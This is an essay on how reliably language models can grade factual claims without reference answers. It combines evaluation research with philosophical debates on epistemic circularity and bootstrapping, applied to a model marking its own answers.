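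Chen and colleagues express the dependence as a formula. They model a judge without references as a hidden solver, which works out its own answer and passes a candidate answer only if the two match. Let c be the probability that the judge's answer is right, and k the number of possible answers. The judge then passes a correct candidate with probability c. It passes a wrong one only if it has made the same mistake, which has probability (1 − c) / (k − 1) if its mistakes fall evenly on the wrong answers. This gives:

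ROC-AUC = ½ × (1 + c − (1 − c) / (k − 1))

With four options, a judge that answers 70% of questions correctly scores 0.80, and one that guesses, with c = 0.25, scores 0.50. When answers are free text, k is very large and the formula becomes (1 + c) / 2, which gives 0.85 for the same 70%. Under the model, these values are upper limits, because noise lowers the score, as does any tendency of the judge and the policy to make the same mistakes. A judge can exceed these limits if seeing the candidate answer helps it reach the right one. In the experiments, judges performed at chance on research-level mathematics, where their competence was close to the guessing rate, but were usable on factual questions and graduate-level science. The experiments also found that a judge's published benchmark accuracy overstated its competence in grading, partly because the model may have seen the benchmark's questions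 before.

### Why recall differs from mathematics

The hidden-solver model assumes that checking an answer is no easier for the judge than producing one. In mathematics, checking is often easier. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some work, but anyone can multiply 89 by 97 to confirm that they do. Similarly, a proof can fail at a single step that a reader can check without having been able to write the proof. No such procedure exists for "The composer was born on 14 May". A judge that has never learned the date has nothing to work through and can only consider whether it sounds plausible.

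Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model gains from checking its own answers. For a model f that generates answers and a model g that verifies them, they define the generation-verification gap as:

gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g's scores) − J(f)

The researchers tested base models from 2023 and 2024 in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. They sampled 128 answers to each question, had the same model score them, and kept those with high scores. The gap is the resulting rise in J, the average quality of the answers, which for these tests means accuracy. A positive gap means the scores carry information the model did not use when it answered. On two sets of mathematics problems, the smallest models gained nothing, but medium and large models gained consistently when they reasoned before scoring. As a share of the possible improvement, the gain grew with the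 computing power used in training. On information retrieval tasks, which depend on stored facts, most of the models did not improve.

Self-checking can work in mathematics and still fail on facts. A model that reasons for longer can check more steps of a calculation, but reasoning can't supply a date the model never learned. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning can help with facts that are stored but hard to retrieve. It can also help with claims the model can check against other things it knows. For example, a model can reject a birth date if it knows the person published something before then.

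### Facts a model recognises but cannot recall

Gekhman and colleagues found that a model can recognise an answer it would not give. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) traced how this ability develops in training. The researchers invented 150 facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight open models on reworded statements of each. The models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters and came from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families. All eight learned to tell the true statement from a false one before they could produce the answer. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to answer collapsed, while their ability to verify declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

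Larger commercial models show the same gap. Asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right half the time. Asked whether a given score was correct, it accepted 80% of the true scores and rejected 88% of the false ones. If two people disagree about such a game and one of them is right, putting both scores to the model singles out the right person 70% of the time and the wrong one 2.4%. In the remaining cases the model accepts both scores or neither. (These figures treat the two verdicts as independent.)

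So "could have answered" is too strict a description of where a closed-book judge works, because the judge also works on facts that the model has seen often enough to recognise but not often enough to recall. How many of those facts it can grade depends on how plausible the false statements are. Davidson and colleagues note that a model will reject "The capital of France is Banana" more easily than "The capital of France is London". The researchers made the false scores in this test by altering true ones, whereas in closed-book grading the false claims come from a language model that gave them a high enough probability to generate them. If that model resembles the judge, the judge may well give them a high probability too.

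Asking GPT-5.4 to reason for longer did not make it a better judge overall, and it accepted more false statements as well as more true ones. Compared with larger models in the same family, smaller GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models lost more of the ability to reject false statements than of the ability to accept true ones. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest, declined most requests for little-known facts, which was sensible given how rarely it got them right, but it was not as cautious when asked to verify them.

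### From classification errors to false statements

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a general link between producing falsehoods and failing to recognise them. It applies to base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training in how to answer. Imagine a test called "Is-It-Valid", in which half the statements are valid ones drawn from the training distribution and half are errors drawn at random. A language model can serve as a classifier in this test: it marks a statement as valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then:

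err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, err_IIV is the share of statements it misclassifies in the test, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it marks as valid and their total probability in the training distribution. Ordinary pretraining tends to make δ small. The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, so real models should do worse than the bound suggests.

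Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364. No date's probability exceeds it, so the model marks every date as an error and δ is 0. The model is right about all the false dates and wrong about the true one. The true date makes up half the test, so err_IIV is ½. The inequality then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

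The inequality also limits misclassification on the test. A well-calibrated base model that makes errors in 10% of its statements can misclassify only about 5% of the test items, provided that there are many more possible errors than valid statements. But the test draws its errors at random, while a judge has to grade the errors that a policy actually makes. Suppose the model wrongly gives 14 May a probability of 0.3. That is far above 1/364, so the classifier marks 14 May as valid, and 14 May is also the false date that the model is most likely to state. This one mistake hardly affects err_IIV, which covers all 364 false dates, but it would matter a great deal in a judge that grades its own model's claims.

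The theorem concerns a classifier based on probabilities, so it sets no limit on what a prompted verdict or a probe can do. But it helps explain which facts cause trouble. No pattern predicts a birthday, so a model must have seen it to know it. Kalai and colleagues show that for such arbitrary facts, a calibrated base model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If that share is 20%, they expect errors on at least 20% of these questions. Later training can teach a model to say "I don't know" instead, which avoids the false statement but gives a judge no basis for grading the claim.

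### Fame, date and language

Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because many texts repeat it. Davidson and colleagues compared closing share prices in the S&P 500 index, basketball scores, and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, which differ in how much people write about them. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash could neither state nor verify the facts with the least coverage. With more coverage, they could verify facts but not state them, and with even more they could do both. They generally did better on recent events than on older ones, because the web has grown. Share prices were the earliest to reach the point where the models could do both, and lottery numbers did not fully reach it for any year.

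A closed-book judge is also likely to be too lenient on claims that used to be true. When the researchers replaced the answer to an invented fact throughout the training text, the models switched to the new answer but went on accepting the old one. Real news changes facts in much the same way, because an article about a company's new chief executive rarely adds that earlier articles are out of date. The commercial models showed traces of the same problem with weekly music charts. They were less likely to reject a false claim that a song held a certain position if the song had held it a week earlier or later than if it was another song from the top ten.

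Language affects both what a judge knows and how it grades. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) reports that judges are much less reliable in languages with less training text, and *LLM Evaluators are Biased across Languages* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators score the same content differently depending on its language. Missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation. In a pilot for *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), M-Prometheus-14B, a judge built for multilingual use, reached a balanced accuracy of only 77.4% even with reference answers.

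### What better models change

Newer models know more, but release date is a poor guide to how much a model knows. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026) tested several models without search on questions about India. On the English history questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 95% correctly, the newer but smaller GPT-5.4 Mini 60%, and Llama 3.1 8B 31%. On art, they scored 75.5%, 65% and 31%. A developer who picks a cheap recent model as a judge may get one that knows less than a larger model from the year before, and whose knowledge varies by subject.

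Even the models with the best closed-book results would make many errors as judges. Claude Mythos Preview scored 70.2% on SimpleQA Verified. Under the hidden-solver formula for free text, a judge with that competence could reach a ROC-AUC of at most about 0.85 on similar questions. Llama scored 31% on Indian history, which would put the limit at about 0.66. Both limits would be higher on easier material.

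Better knowledge also changes which errors are left to catch. In mathematics, Song and colleagues found that the benefit of verification grew with the verifier's capability and shrank with the generator's. They note that when a model is right 99% of the time, its remaining mistakes are likely to be subtle. If the same holds for factual claims, a stronger judge will catch more of an older model's mistakes, but a policy that improves along with the judge will make fewer easy-to-catch mistakes.

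## Can a model prove its reliability by marking its own record?

Measuring a judge's accuracy requires correct answers obtained without the judge's help. A developer who has none might try to estimate a model's reliability from its own verdicts. Suppose the model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. If it then marks each answer using the same belief that produced it, it will mark all 100 as correct, and its record will show 100% accuracy instead of 70%.

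Few people would accept a record that a model had marked itself, but it is hard to say what rule this procedure breaks. Philosophers have argued about it for decades, usually with human sight or memory in place of the model, because people seem to have no way of checking their senses without using them. Some philosophers defend the procedure for humans, so it matters whether their defence also covers a language model.

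### Checking the senses with the senses

The modern debate starts from Alston's *Epistemic Circularity* (1986). Alston calls a source of belief reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs in the situations where people normally use it. Suppose someone looks out of the kitchen window and believes there is a goldfinch outside. A second person could check by looking, but that also relies on sense perception. So does using a camera, since someone has to look at the photograph. The senses also help people predict events, and different observers usually agree, but people rely on their senses to find out whether a prediction came true or whether others agree.

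The simplest argument for the reliability of the senses is a track record:

1. At time t₁, someone formed the perceptual belief p₁, and p₁ is true.
2. At time t₂, someone formed the perceptual belief p₂, and p₂ is true.
3. The same holds for nearly all of a large and varied sample of such beliefs.
4. Therefore, sense perception is a reliable source of belief.

An argument is logically circular if its conclusion is also one of its premises, as in "p, therefore p". The track-record argument is not logically circular, because its premises are about goldfinches and trees, not the reliability of the senses. But the only grounds anyone has for asserting that p₁ is true come from sense perception, so a person who uses the argument is already relying on its conclusion in practice. Alston calls this epistemic circularity. He notes that it arises from the human situation and not from the argument's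 logic, since beings with another way of finding out about goldfinches could use the same premises without circularity.

Alston calls a source basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability needs premises from that source. He thinks it plausible that perception, memory and reasoning are all basic.

Alston concludes that the track-record argument can justify its conclusion even though it is epistemically circular. Suppose that a perceptual belief is justified whenever it arises from experience in the usual way and the person has no reason to doubt it. Someone who sees a goldfinch can then be justified in believing that it is there without first having a justified view about the senses in general. The argument's premises are therefore justified before its conclusion is, and they can justify that conclusion.

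A critic may insist that experience justifies a belief only if the person also has a justified belief that such experience is reliable. Alston replies that this demand never ends. If experience alone is not enough, by the same reasoning experience plus the extra belief is not enough without a further belief that the combination is reliable. Some condition has to be sufficient without a further belief about its reliability, and he sees no reason why that condition should not be experience alone.

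He concedes that the argument cannot persuade anyone who really doubts the senses, because they would not accept its premises. Nor can anyone show that every belief used in the argument is justified. Showing that the belief about the goldfinch is justified requires a principle about when perceptual beliefs are justified. Defending that principle requires the claim that perception is reliable, so the argument's conclusion becomes one of its premises.

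The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes a more damaging concession that Alston made later, in 1993. He observed that a crystal-ball gazer can make the same argument, since if crystal balls are reliable, their track record will show it. The argument therefore doesn't help us decide which sources to trust, which is usually why we ask about reliability.

### Roxanne's fuel gauge

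In 2000 Jonathan Vogel moved the problem from the senses to a car. Roxanne's fuel gauge is in fact reliable, but she has never checked it and has no information about whether it works. Barnett (2013), in *What’s the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, tells the story over ten days:

1. On the first day, Roxanne sees that the gauge reads "full".
2. Because of that reading, she believes that the tank is full.
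3. She puts the two beliefs together and infers that the gauge was right on this occasion.
4. On the second day the gauge reads "¼", so she believes that the tank is a quarter full and again infers that the gauge was right.
5. After ten days she has a record of ten correct readings out of ten, and she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

Vogel calls this bootstrapping, which means inferring that a source is reliable from a record of its outputs, each accepted only because the source reported it. Roxanne has never looked inside the tank, so she would have given a broken gauge the same perfect record. Yet it is hard to find a faulty step in her reasoning. Her eyesight is reliable, the gauge is reliable, and generalising from a run of cases is a reliable way to reason. Reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, which implies that Roxanne is justified in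 believing her gauge works. Vogel takes this as evidence against reliabilism.

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem extends well beyond reliabilism. Under a principle he called KR, a potential source can give a person knowledge only if that person knows the source is reliable. Any theory that rejects KR lets people first gain knowledge from a source and then use that knowledge to learn that the source is reliable. Such theories include evidence-based ones that let evidence support a belief before anyone knows that this kind of evidence can be trusted. This is the problem of easy knowledge, in which a theory lets people gain knowledge with implausibly little effort.

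*First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (McBride, 2017) discusses another of Cohen's examples, set in a furniture shop. Cohen's son wants a red table and worries that the one in front of them is white with red lights shining on it. Cohen replies that the table looks red, so it is red, and therefore it isn't white with red lights shining on it. The logic is valid, but the boy has learned nothing about the lights, since a white table under red lights would have looked the same.

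### The problem of the criterion

Accepting KR is not enough to stop Roxanne, because it requires her to know that her gauge is reliable but not to know this beforehand. If beliefs become knowledge by fitting together well, she could gain all her knowledge at once on the tenth day, when her ten beliefs about the tank and her belief that the gauge is reliable form a perfectly coherent set. To prevent this, the principle has to require that she know the gauge is reliable before she can learn anything from it, and independently of its readings.

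For a fuel gauge this is easy to satisfy. When the stricter principle applies to every source, however, it produces what philosophers call the problem of the criterion, which goes back to the Pyrrhonian sceptics of antiquity:

1. A person can know that a belief from source K is true only after knowing that K is reliable.
2. A person can know that K is reliable only after knowing that some beliefs from K are true.

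A different source could supply the knowledge that the second statement requires, but that source would need its own check. People have only a few sources of belief, so they must eventually return to one they have already used. If both statements hold for every source, nobody knows anything.

Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, tried to avoid the problem by rejecting the second statement. He held that people know directly, through common sense, that their faculties are reliable, rather than inferring it from a record. But then common sense must be reliable too, and the only support for that is common sense itself. Crispin Wright has proposed that people are entitled to assume their senses are reliable without evidence, because no inquiry could begin otherwise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this seems to show that trusting the senses is practical,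 which a sceptic can accept.

Steup (2019), in *Easy Knowledge, Circularity, and the Puzzle of Reliability Knowledge*, accepts that perceptual knowledge and knowledge of the reliability of perception each require the other. On this view, the circle is harmless because a person can have both at the same time, without either coming first. The proposal avoids the regress, but it requires a good reason to believe that perception is reliable that doesn't amount to a record like Roxanne's, and such a reason is difficult to identify.

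### What is wrong with the circle?

One explanation is that the circular argument fails only as a means of persuasion. Peter Markie, in *Easy knowledge* (2005), and James Pryor both defend versions of this view. Reid remarked that it would be ridiculous to settle whether a man is honest by asking him. His remark fits this explanation, because anyone who doubts the man's honesty will also doubt his answer. It doesn't follow that someone without those doubts reasons badly.

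Michael Bergmann extended this account in 2004 by distinguishing malignant from benign circularity. If someone suspects that their colour vision is faulty, the suspicion undermines all their beliefs about colours, so an argument that uses those beliefs to remove the suspicion is malignant. If they have no such suspicion, the same reasoning can be benign and can lead to knowledge. This distinction explains why a circular argument feels useless in a dispute, but not what is wrong with Roxanne's reasoning, because she has no doubts about her gauge and nobody has challenged her.

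Richard Fumerton and Vogel conclude, more harshly, that circular reasoning gives no one justification, not even people who had no doubts. "You cannot use perception to justify the reliability of perception!" Fumerton wrote in 1995, and he called such attempts pathetic. Both philosophers think a theory of knowledge that permits such reasoning is refuted by doing so.

James Van Cleve accepts easy knowledge, even in cases like Roxanne's, because he thinks the alternative, having no knowledge, is worse. He argues that if people had to establish perception's reliability without using perception before they could rely on it, they could never rely on it.

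Ernest Sosa tries to defend this circular reasoning by distinguishing two levels of knowledge. Animal knowledge is true belief from a reliable source. Reflective knowledge also requires a coherent view of one's sources and of why they are reliable. People start with animal knowledge of the world and use it to learn how their eyes and memories work, which gives them reflective knowledge. This is an attractive account of how people came to understand vision, but Cohen and Van Cleve object that it still makes knowledge of reliability too easy. Roxanne can gain animal knowledge of the fuel level from her gauge, infer from it that the gauge is reliable, and then claim reflective knowledge, all from the same ten readings.

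Barnett thinks Roxanne made her mistake earlier, on the first day, when she believed that the tank was full. In his view, nobody may rely on a questionable source about anything, so using one to assess itself is not a special kind of error. He argues that she cannot keep her beliefs about the tank and reject only her conclusion about the gauge. A broken gauge that picked one of five readings at random would match the tank on ten days in a row about once in ten million attempts, so anyone justified in believing that all ten readings were correct can hardly remain undecided about the gauge. Since Roxanne's conclusion is unacceptable, Barnett infers that she was never justified in believing the readings.

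He does not think that people should simply ignore a source they haven't checked. How far they should believe it depends on its expected reliability, which is an average over the possibilities, weighted by how probable each one is:

ER = Σ Pr(reliability = r) × r

If a source that answers yes-or-no questions is equally likely to be perfect or to be guessing, its expected reliability is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75. A person should also be 75% confident in any answer it gives, provided they have no other information about the question and the source doesn't favour one answer over the other. Someone who follows this rule cannot bootstrap, because over 100 answers they expect 75 to be correct, the same number they expected before asking.

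Asking a source directly about its own reliability works slightly differently. Barnett imagines an island where knights always answer correctly and fools answer at random. A visitor meets an inhabitant who is equally likely to be either, and asks whether he is a knight. A knight will certainly say yes, and a fool will say yes half the time, so the probability that a man who says yes is a knight is:

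(1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + ½ × ½) = ⅔

So a yes is weak evidence. It raises the probability of a knight from a half to two thirds only because the visitor has ruled out a third type of inhabitant, the knave, who always answers incorrectly and so also says yes. If all three types start out equally likely, a yes raises the probability of a knight and of a knave to 0.4 each, and the source's expected reliability stays at 0.5.

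If Barnett's rule applied to eyesight and memory, it would be the strict principle that leads to scepticism, so he limits it to external sources such as gauges and other people's testimony. He suggests that a person may rely on their own faculties without first establishing that they are reliable. Reid thought the two cases were alike, and Barnett only sketches his reasons for disagreeing. But a developer who uses a language model needs only the part of Barnett's view about external sources.

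### The model's 100 out of 100

The self-marking model repeats Roxanne's procedure almost exactly. Its answers correspond to the gauge's readings, and the beliefs it uses for marking correspond to her beliefs about the tank. In both cases the two had to match. A model that got only 30 questions right would also have awarded itself 100, so for every level of accuracy r:

P(100 marks out of 100 | accuracy = r) = 1

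A result that is equally probable whatever the accuracy can't favour one level of accuracy over another. Compare this with marking from an independent answer key, which would show 70 correct answers. If the questions are independent of each other, that result is far more probable from a model with an accuracy of 70% than from one with an accuracy of 90%:

(0.7 / 0.9)⁷⁰ × (0.3 / 0.1)³⁰ ≈ 4.7 million

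The example assumes that the model always stands by its answers. Real models sometimes reject an answer when asked about it again. Because a model can fail this check, the result may provide some information about its reliability.

Roxanne's gauge was reliable, so she reached a true conclusion by bad reasoning. The model's record contains 30 false entries and leads the developer to a false conclusion. Even Alston's permissive view is little help to the developer, because the argument can justify its conclusion only if its premises are justified. On a reliabilist account, that requires a reliable source, and a model that is wrong three times in ten hardly qualifies. The developer cannot tell from the record alone whether the model is more like Roxanne's gauge or a broken one.

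The model's verdicts reach the developer from outside, as a stranger's testimony would, whatever the model itself may be entitled to believe. Perhaps a model that has beliefs may trust them without checking them first, as a person may trust their own memory. Whether a model can have justified beliefs at all is disputed, but the developer doesn't need to settle that. Suppose the developer began by thinking, as in Barnett's calculation, that the model was equally likely to be perfect or guessing on yes-or-no questions. After reading a self-marked record of 100 out of 100, the developer should still expect about 75 correct answers.

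A more important difference from human perception is that people can check a language model against the world without relying on the model. Alston and Van Cleve defend circular arguments because people cannot do this for perception as a whole. To check a model's claims, people can look up a birth date in a parish register, repeat a measurement or ask a specialist. Alston imagined beings who could check human perception by some other means, and people are in roughly that position towards a model. In his terms, the model is not a basic source, because there can be good arguments for its reliability that take no premises from it.

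The main reason for tolerating this circularity therefore doesn't apply to models. Van Cleve accepts easy knowledge because he thinks the only alternative is to know nothing, but a developer who refuses to count the model's self-marking loses no other knowledge. A developer can also meet the strict version of Cohen's principle, which requires knowing that the model is reliable before believing its verdicts, by comparing a sample of them with documents and observations. The reliability of human observation remains an unsolved philosophical problem, but the same problem applies to fuel gauges, and no mechanic would take it as a reason to accept a gauge's own readings as proof of its accuracy.

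The outside test has to be independent of the model. GPT-4 wrote the faulty MT-Bench references that Krumdick and colleagues rewrote, so anyone who had used them to grade GPT-4 would have been partly checking the model against itself without noticing. The risk grows as models write more of the reference answers, encyclopedia entries and news articles that people might use to check them.

### Can calibration remove the circle?

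Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that no improvement to a model judge can solve this problem. They discuss agents, systems in which a language model calls other programs as tools and acts on the results. In one of their examples, an agent calls a tool named "risk expert" to assess a task. The tool passes the question to a second language model, which returns "High risk". The agent's software then records this output as a tool result, just as it would record a database entry or a sensor reading. They call this semantic laundering, because a guess that no observation supports is treated as an observation once it has passed through a trusted interface.

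They divide tools into observers, such as sensors and databases; computations, which transform existing observations; and generators, such as language models, which produce new statements. In their central theorem, they argue that circular justification is inevitable in a system with three features: it treats the outputs of the agent and its tools as statements of the same kind, it accepts every tool result as an observation, and it lets statements from language models affect how firmly it asserts something. They conclude that larger models, model judges and calibration of the judge "cannot eliminate the problem".

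This is right as a criticism of record-keeping. A closed-book verdict is an estimate, and software that stores it as an observation misleads later users about what supports it. If the judge's verdict is the only evidence in the record, wording it better or more confidently adds no evidence.

But the theorem proves much less than the conclusion about calibration, because it assumes that the system treats every tool result as an observation. Romanchuk and Bondar acknowledge this, and add that labelling generators correctly and keeping their outputs out of the observations prevents laundering. The theorem is therefore about systems that mislabel verdicts, and a system can use a judge without mislabelling its verdicts.

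The proof also concludes too quickly that two statements came from the same epistemic process. It establishes only that one model's statement affects the status of another statement of the same type. Two witnesses to an accident also produce statements of the same type, and the second can still corroborate the first if the witnesses didn't confer. Whether two language models resemble independent witnesses depends on how often they make the same mistakes, and we can't determine that by classifying tools.

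Roxanne's case shows that classifying a source as an observer or a generator doesn't determine whether reasoning from it is circular. Her fuel gauge is a sensor, so it would count as an observer and its readings as legitimate observations. She still reasons in a circle when she uses those readings to certify the gauge. And a generator can provide useful evidence if someone has compared its verdicts with the facts.

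Calibrating a judge's scores can help if the adjustment uses information from outside the model. Suppose a developer checks 100 of the model's answers against independent sources, finds that 70 are correct, and then treats the model's "true" as a truth score of 0.7 instead of 1. The 100 checks are new observations. By Romanchuk and Bondar's own definition, a step that introduces new observations strengthens the support for a statement, so this kind of calibration can strengthen support even though they say calibration cannot. Their claim holds for an adjustment that uses only the model's own outputs, such as tuning its scores until its answers agree with each other, which the self-marking model's answers already do perfectly.

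They might reply that the checks support a claim about the judge, not the particular statement it is grading. They hold that a statement's standing depends only on how accepted rules of inference connect it to observations, and never on the quality of whatever produced it. A reliabilist such as Alston would reject this view, and it conflicts with how people ordinarily use instruments. A doctor who reads a positive test result relies on earlier trials that measured how often the test is right, even though none of those trials involved the patient. The doctor can cite the trials to justify giving the result weight, but should still record it as a test result with a known error rate. A developer can treat a calibrated verdict the same way, as long as the new claims resemble those in the sample.

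## Which self-checks can count as evidence?

A self-marked score of 100 out of 100 is not evidence of a model's accuracy, because the model would have produced it however accurate it was. Some other self-checks can provide evidence because the model can fail them. For example, if a model gives a composer's birthday as 14 May, and then as 3 June when a developer asks again, the developer knows that at least one answer is wrong without looking anything up.

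### Tests that nobody can fail

Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me* (2010), starts from an old idea in epistemology: an investigation that could not have counted against a conclusion cannot support it either. An investigation of a proposition p is "no-lose" if it meets three conditions:

1. At the start, the investigator has no justification for believing p.
2. The investigator knows at the start that, at a specific later time, they will have no justification for believing that p is false.
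3. The investigator also knows that if p is true, they will have justification for believing it at that time.

Titelbaum holds that, with a few exceptions, a theory of knowledge is false if it allows such investigations. In the paper's example, the King of England has heard from an unreliable source that a visiting jester, Giacomo, is a ladies' man. He orders Giacomo to tell the court about his conquests, truthfully if he has any and with convincing inventions if he doesn't. The penalty for disobedience is death, so the King knows beforehand that he will hear stories of conquests. Giacomo really is a ladies' man, and every story is true. Even so, the King has learned nothing about the rumour, because he would have heard such stories whether or not it was true. Similarly, a developer who has a model mark its own answers, knowing that it will stand by all of them, learns nothing about its accuracy,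 even if the model happens to be accurate.

Vogel, who invented the example of Roxanne and her fuel gauge, had already considered and rejected this diagnosis. He pointed out that the process by which people know they are conscious is surely reliable, even though it can't give any other answer. Titelbaum replies that this process fails the first condition, because anyone able to investigate whether they are conscious is already justified in believing that they are. Another apparent counterexample is a mathematician who checks the whole numbers one by one for a certain property. The search may find a number with that property but can never show that there is none. This is a legitimate method, and it falls outside the definition because the mathematician can't name a time by which the search would have succeeded.

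A theory can rule out no-lose investigations only by accepting a contentious claim. One option is that nobody is ever justified in believing anything, and another is that justification doesn't always extend to what follows from a justified belief. A third, which Crispin Wright defends, is that people have an unearned entitlement to trust their basic faculties, so the first condition never holds for those faculties. The fourth is that people who lack justification can always tell that they lack it. This works because ending a no-lose investigation without justification would be a sign that p is false, so anyone who could notice the lack would have evidence against p. A reliabilist who rejects all four options has to accept that Roxanne can certify her gauge.

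The definition is too narrow for practical purposes. If there were a one-in-a-thousand chance that Giacomo would confess to lifelong celibacy, the King could no longer be sure of the outcome, so the evening would not count as a no-lose investigation, even though the evidence would be hardly any better.

### Feeding conclusions back in

Jonathan Weisberg, also in 2010, located the error in the last step of Roxanne's reasoning, where she generalises from ten correct readings to the claim that the gauge is reliable. In *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*, Briesen describes Weisberg's No Feedback principle as a constraint on inductive reasoning. Roughly, conclusions drawn from a set of data can't help to support a further claim that the data alone would not make probable enough.

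Barnett adapts one of Weisberg's examples. Charles knows that his barometer is either reliable, meaning right 95% of the time, or perfectly reliable, and he thinks the two equally likely. He reads it on 100 days, becomes certain of the air pressure each time, and counts 100 correct readings. A barometer that is right 95% of the time would be right 100 times in a row in only about 0.6% of such runs, so Charles becomes more than 99% sure that his is perfect. But his data are only a list of "high" and "low" readings, which leave the probability at 50%. His added confidence comes from using his own conclusions about the air pressure as evidence that the readings were correct.

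Developers are more likely to make Charles's mistake than Roxanne's. They often have good outside evidence that a judge is fairly accurate, and they may be tempted to have it grade a long record of its own verdicts. Even with the outside evidence, those grades don't justify concluding that the judge is more than fairly accurate.

But No Feedback may put the fault in the wrong place. Titelbaum describes a case with no inductive step. Roxanne knows that her gauge is either always right or always wrong. She reads "full", believes the tank is full, and deduces that the reading is correct and therefore that the gauge is always right. No Feedback limits induction, so it doesn't block this argument. Barnett thinks Charles went wrong earlier, when he became certain of the pressure. On his view, Charles should have been 97.5% confident in each reading, the average of the two possibilities, and would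 then have had no perfect record to generalise from. According to Barnett, Weisberg replied to an objection from Roger White by allowing that the step to reject might come earlier.

Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, object that the principle forbids too much. They call Weisberg's blanket rejection of this type of reasoning "both unwarranted and unwelcome". They draw on an older discussion in the philosophy of science to argue that fairly modest restrictions are enough to block Roxanne's reasoning.

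The best-known account of such reasoning in science is Clark Glymour's, from 1980. On his account, scientists can use a hypothesis to test itself, provided that the data could have counted against it. For example, a chemist might test the law that, for a fixed amount of gas, pressure times volume is proportional to temperature. She finds the constant of proportionality by applying the law to a first set of measurements. Then she heats the gas and uses the constant to predict the new pressure. She has relied on the law to test it, but the second measurement can still contradict her prediction. By contrast, no reading of Roxanne's gauge can contradict her belief about the tank, because she takes the belief from the gauge.

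This rule is better than a ban because it permits the chemist's test and excludes Roxanne's. But like the no-lose definition, it also accepts nearly useless tests, such as one that a bad theory would fail only once in a thousand tries.

### How much a pass is worth

Probability theory puts a number on the difference. If a source passes a check, Bayes' theorem gives the new odds that the source is reliable:

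odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | reliable) / P(pass | unreliable)

The likelihood ratio of a result is the chance that a reliable source would get it divided by the chance that an unreliable one would. When models mark themselves, every model passes, so the ratio is 1 and a pass doesn't change the odds that a model is reliable. Suppose that reliable sources pass another check 95% of the time and unreliable ones 60% of the time. A pass then has a ratio of 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6, which is weak evidence of reliability and raises a probability of 50% to 61%. A failure has a ratio of 0.05 / 0.40, or 0.125, which is strong evidence of unreliability and lowers the probability from 50% to 11%.

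The same arithmetic confirms the old idea behind Titelbaum's argument. Before running the check, a developer who thinks the source is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable should expect a 77.5% chance of a pass. The developer's confidence in the source after a pass and after a failure, weighted by the chance of each, averages 50%, which is where it started. This holds for every check, so if a pass would raise a developer's confidence, a failure must lower it.

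A check can also separate reliable sources from one kind of unreliable source but not from another. On Barnett's island, a man's claim to be a knight has a likelihood ratio of 2 if the alternative is a fool, who answers at random, but only 1 if it is a knave, who would certainly say the same. Barnett uses this point against Keith DeRose's defence of Descartes's attempt to show by reasoning that reason is reliable. DeRose observed that a faculty can turn out to undermine itself, so it is some evidence of reliability if it doesn't. Barnett answers that Descartes feared a demon had made his reason systematically wrong, and a faculty like that would pass this check.

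Even when there are only knights and fools, what a source says about itself can be weaker evidence than what it says about others. If an inhabitant says that someone else is a knight, there is a 75% chance that this is true, compared with 67% when he says it of himself. A fool can wrongly call another person either a knight or a fool, but the only mistake he can make about himself is to say he is a knight, so all the errors in self-descriptions are among the favourable answers.

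A model can't supply the pass rates alone. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 accepted 80% of true basketball scores and 12% of false ones, so its acceptance of a score has a likelihood ratio of 6.7. They could measure these rates because they had the true scores.

The rates also depend on which cases the developer counts. Briesen discusses a version of this difficulty that philosophers call the generality problem. When a woman recognises a maple tree through a closed window, we can describe her as identifying a tree by sight, which is very reliable, or as identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which usually isn't. Similarly, re-asking a model may have a high likelihood ratio for questions about chemistry and a ratio close to 1 for questions about minor footballers. An average over both would mislead anyone grading a claim about a footballer.

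### What a model can check alone

Suppose the composer was born on 14 March, but a model has firmly learned the date as 14 May. The table lists five checks that a developer can run without an outside source. For each, it gives a result that would expose an error and the result this model would produce.

| Check | What the developer asks | Result that exposes an error | Result from a stable false belief |
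|---|---|---|---|
| Re-asking | The same question again | A different date | 14 May |
| Paraphrase | "What date is her birthday?" | A different date | 14 May |
| Negation | "Is it false that she was born on 14 May?" | Yes, from a model that had accepted the date | No |
| Coherence | How probable is it that she was born on 14 May, and that she wasn't? | 0.8 and 0.5, which add up to 1.3 | 0.9 and 0.1 |
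| Consequences | "Was she born in May?" | No | Yes |

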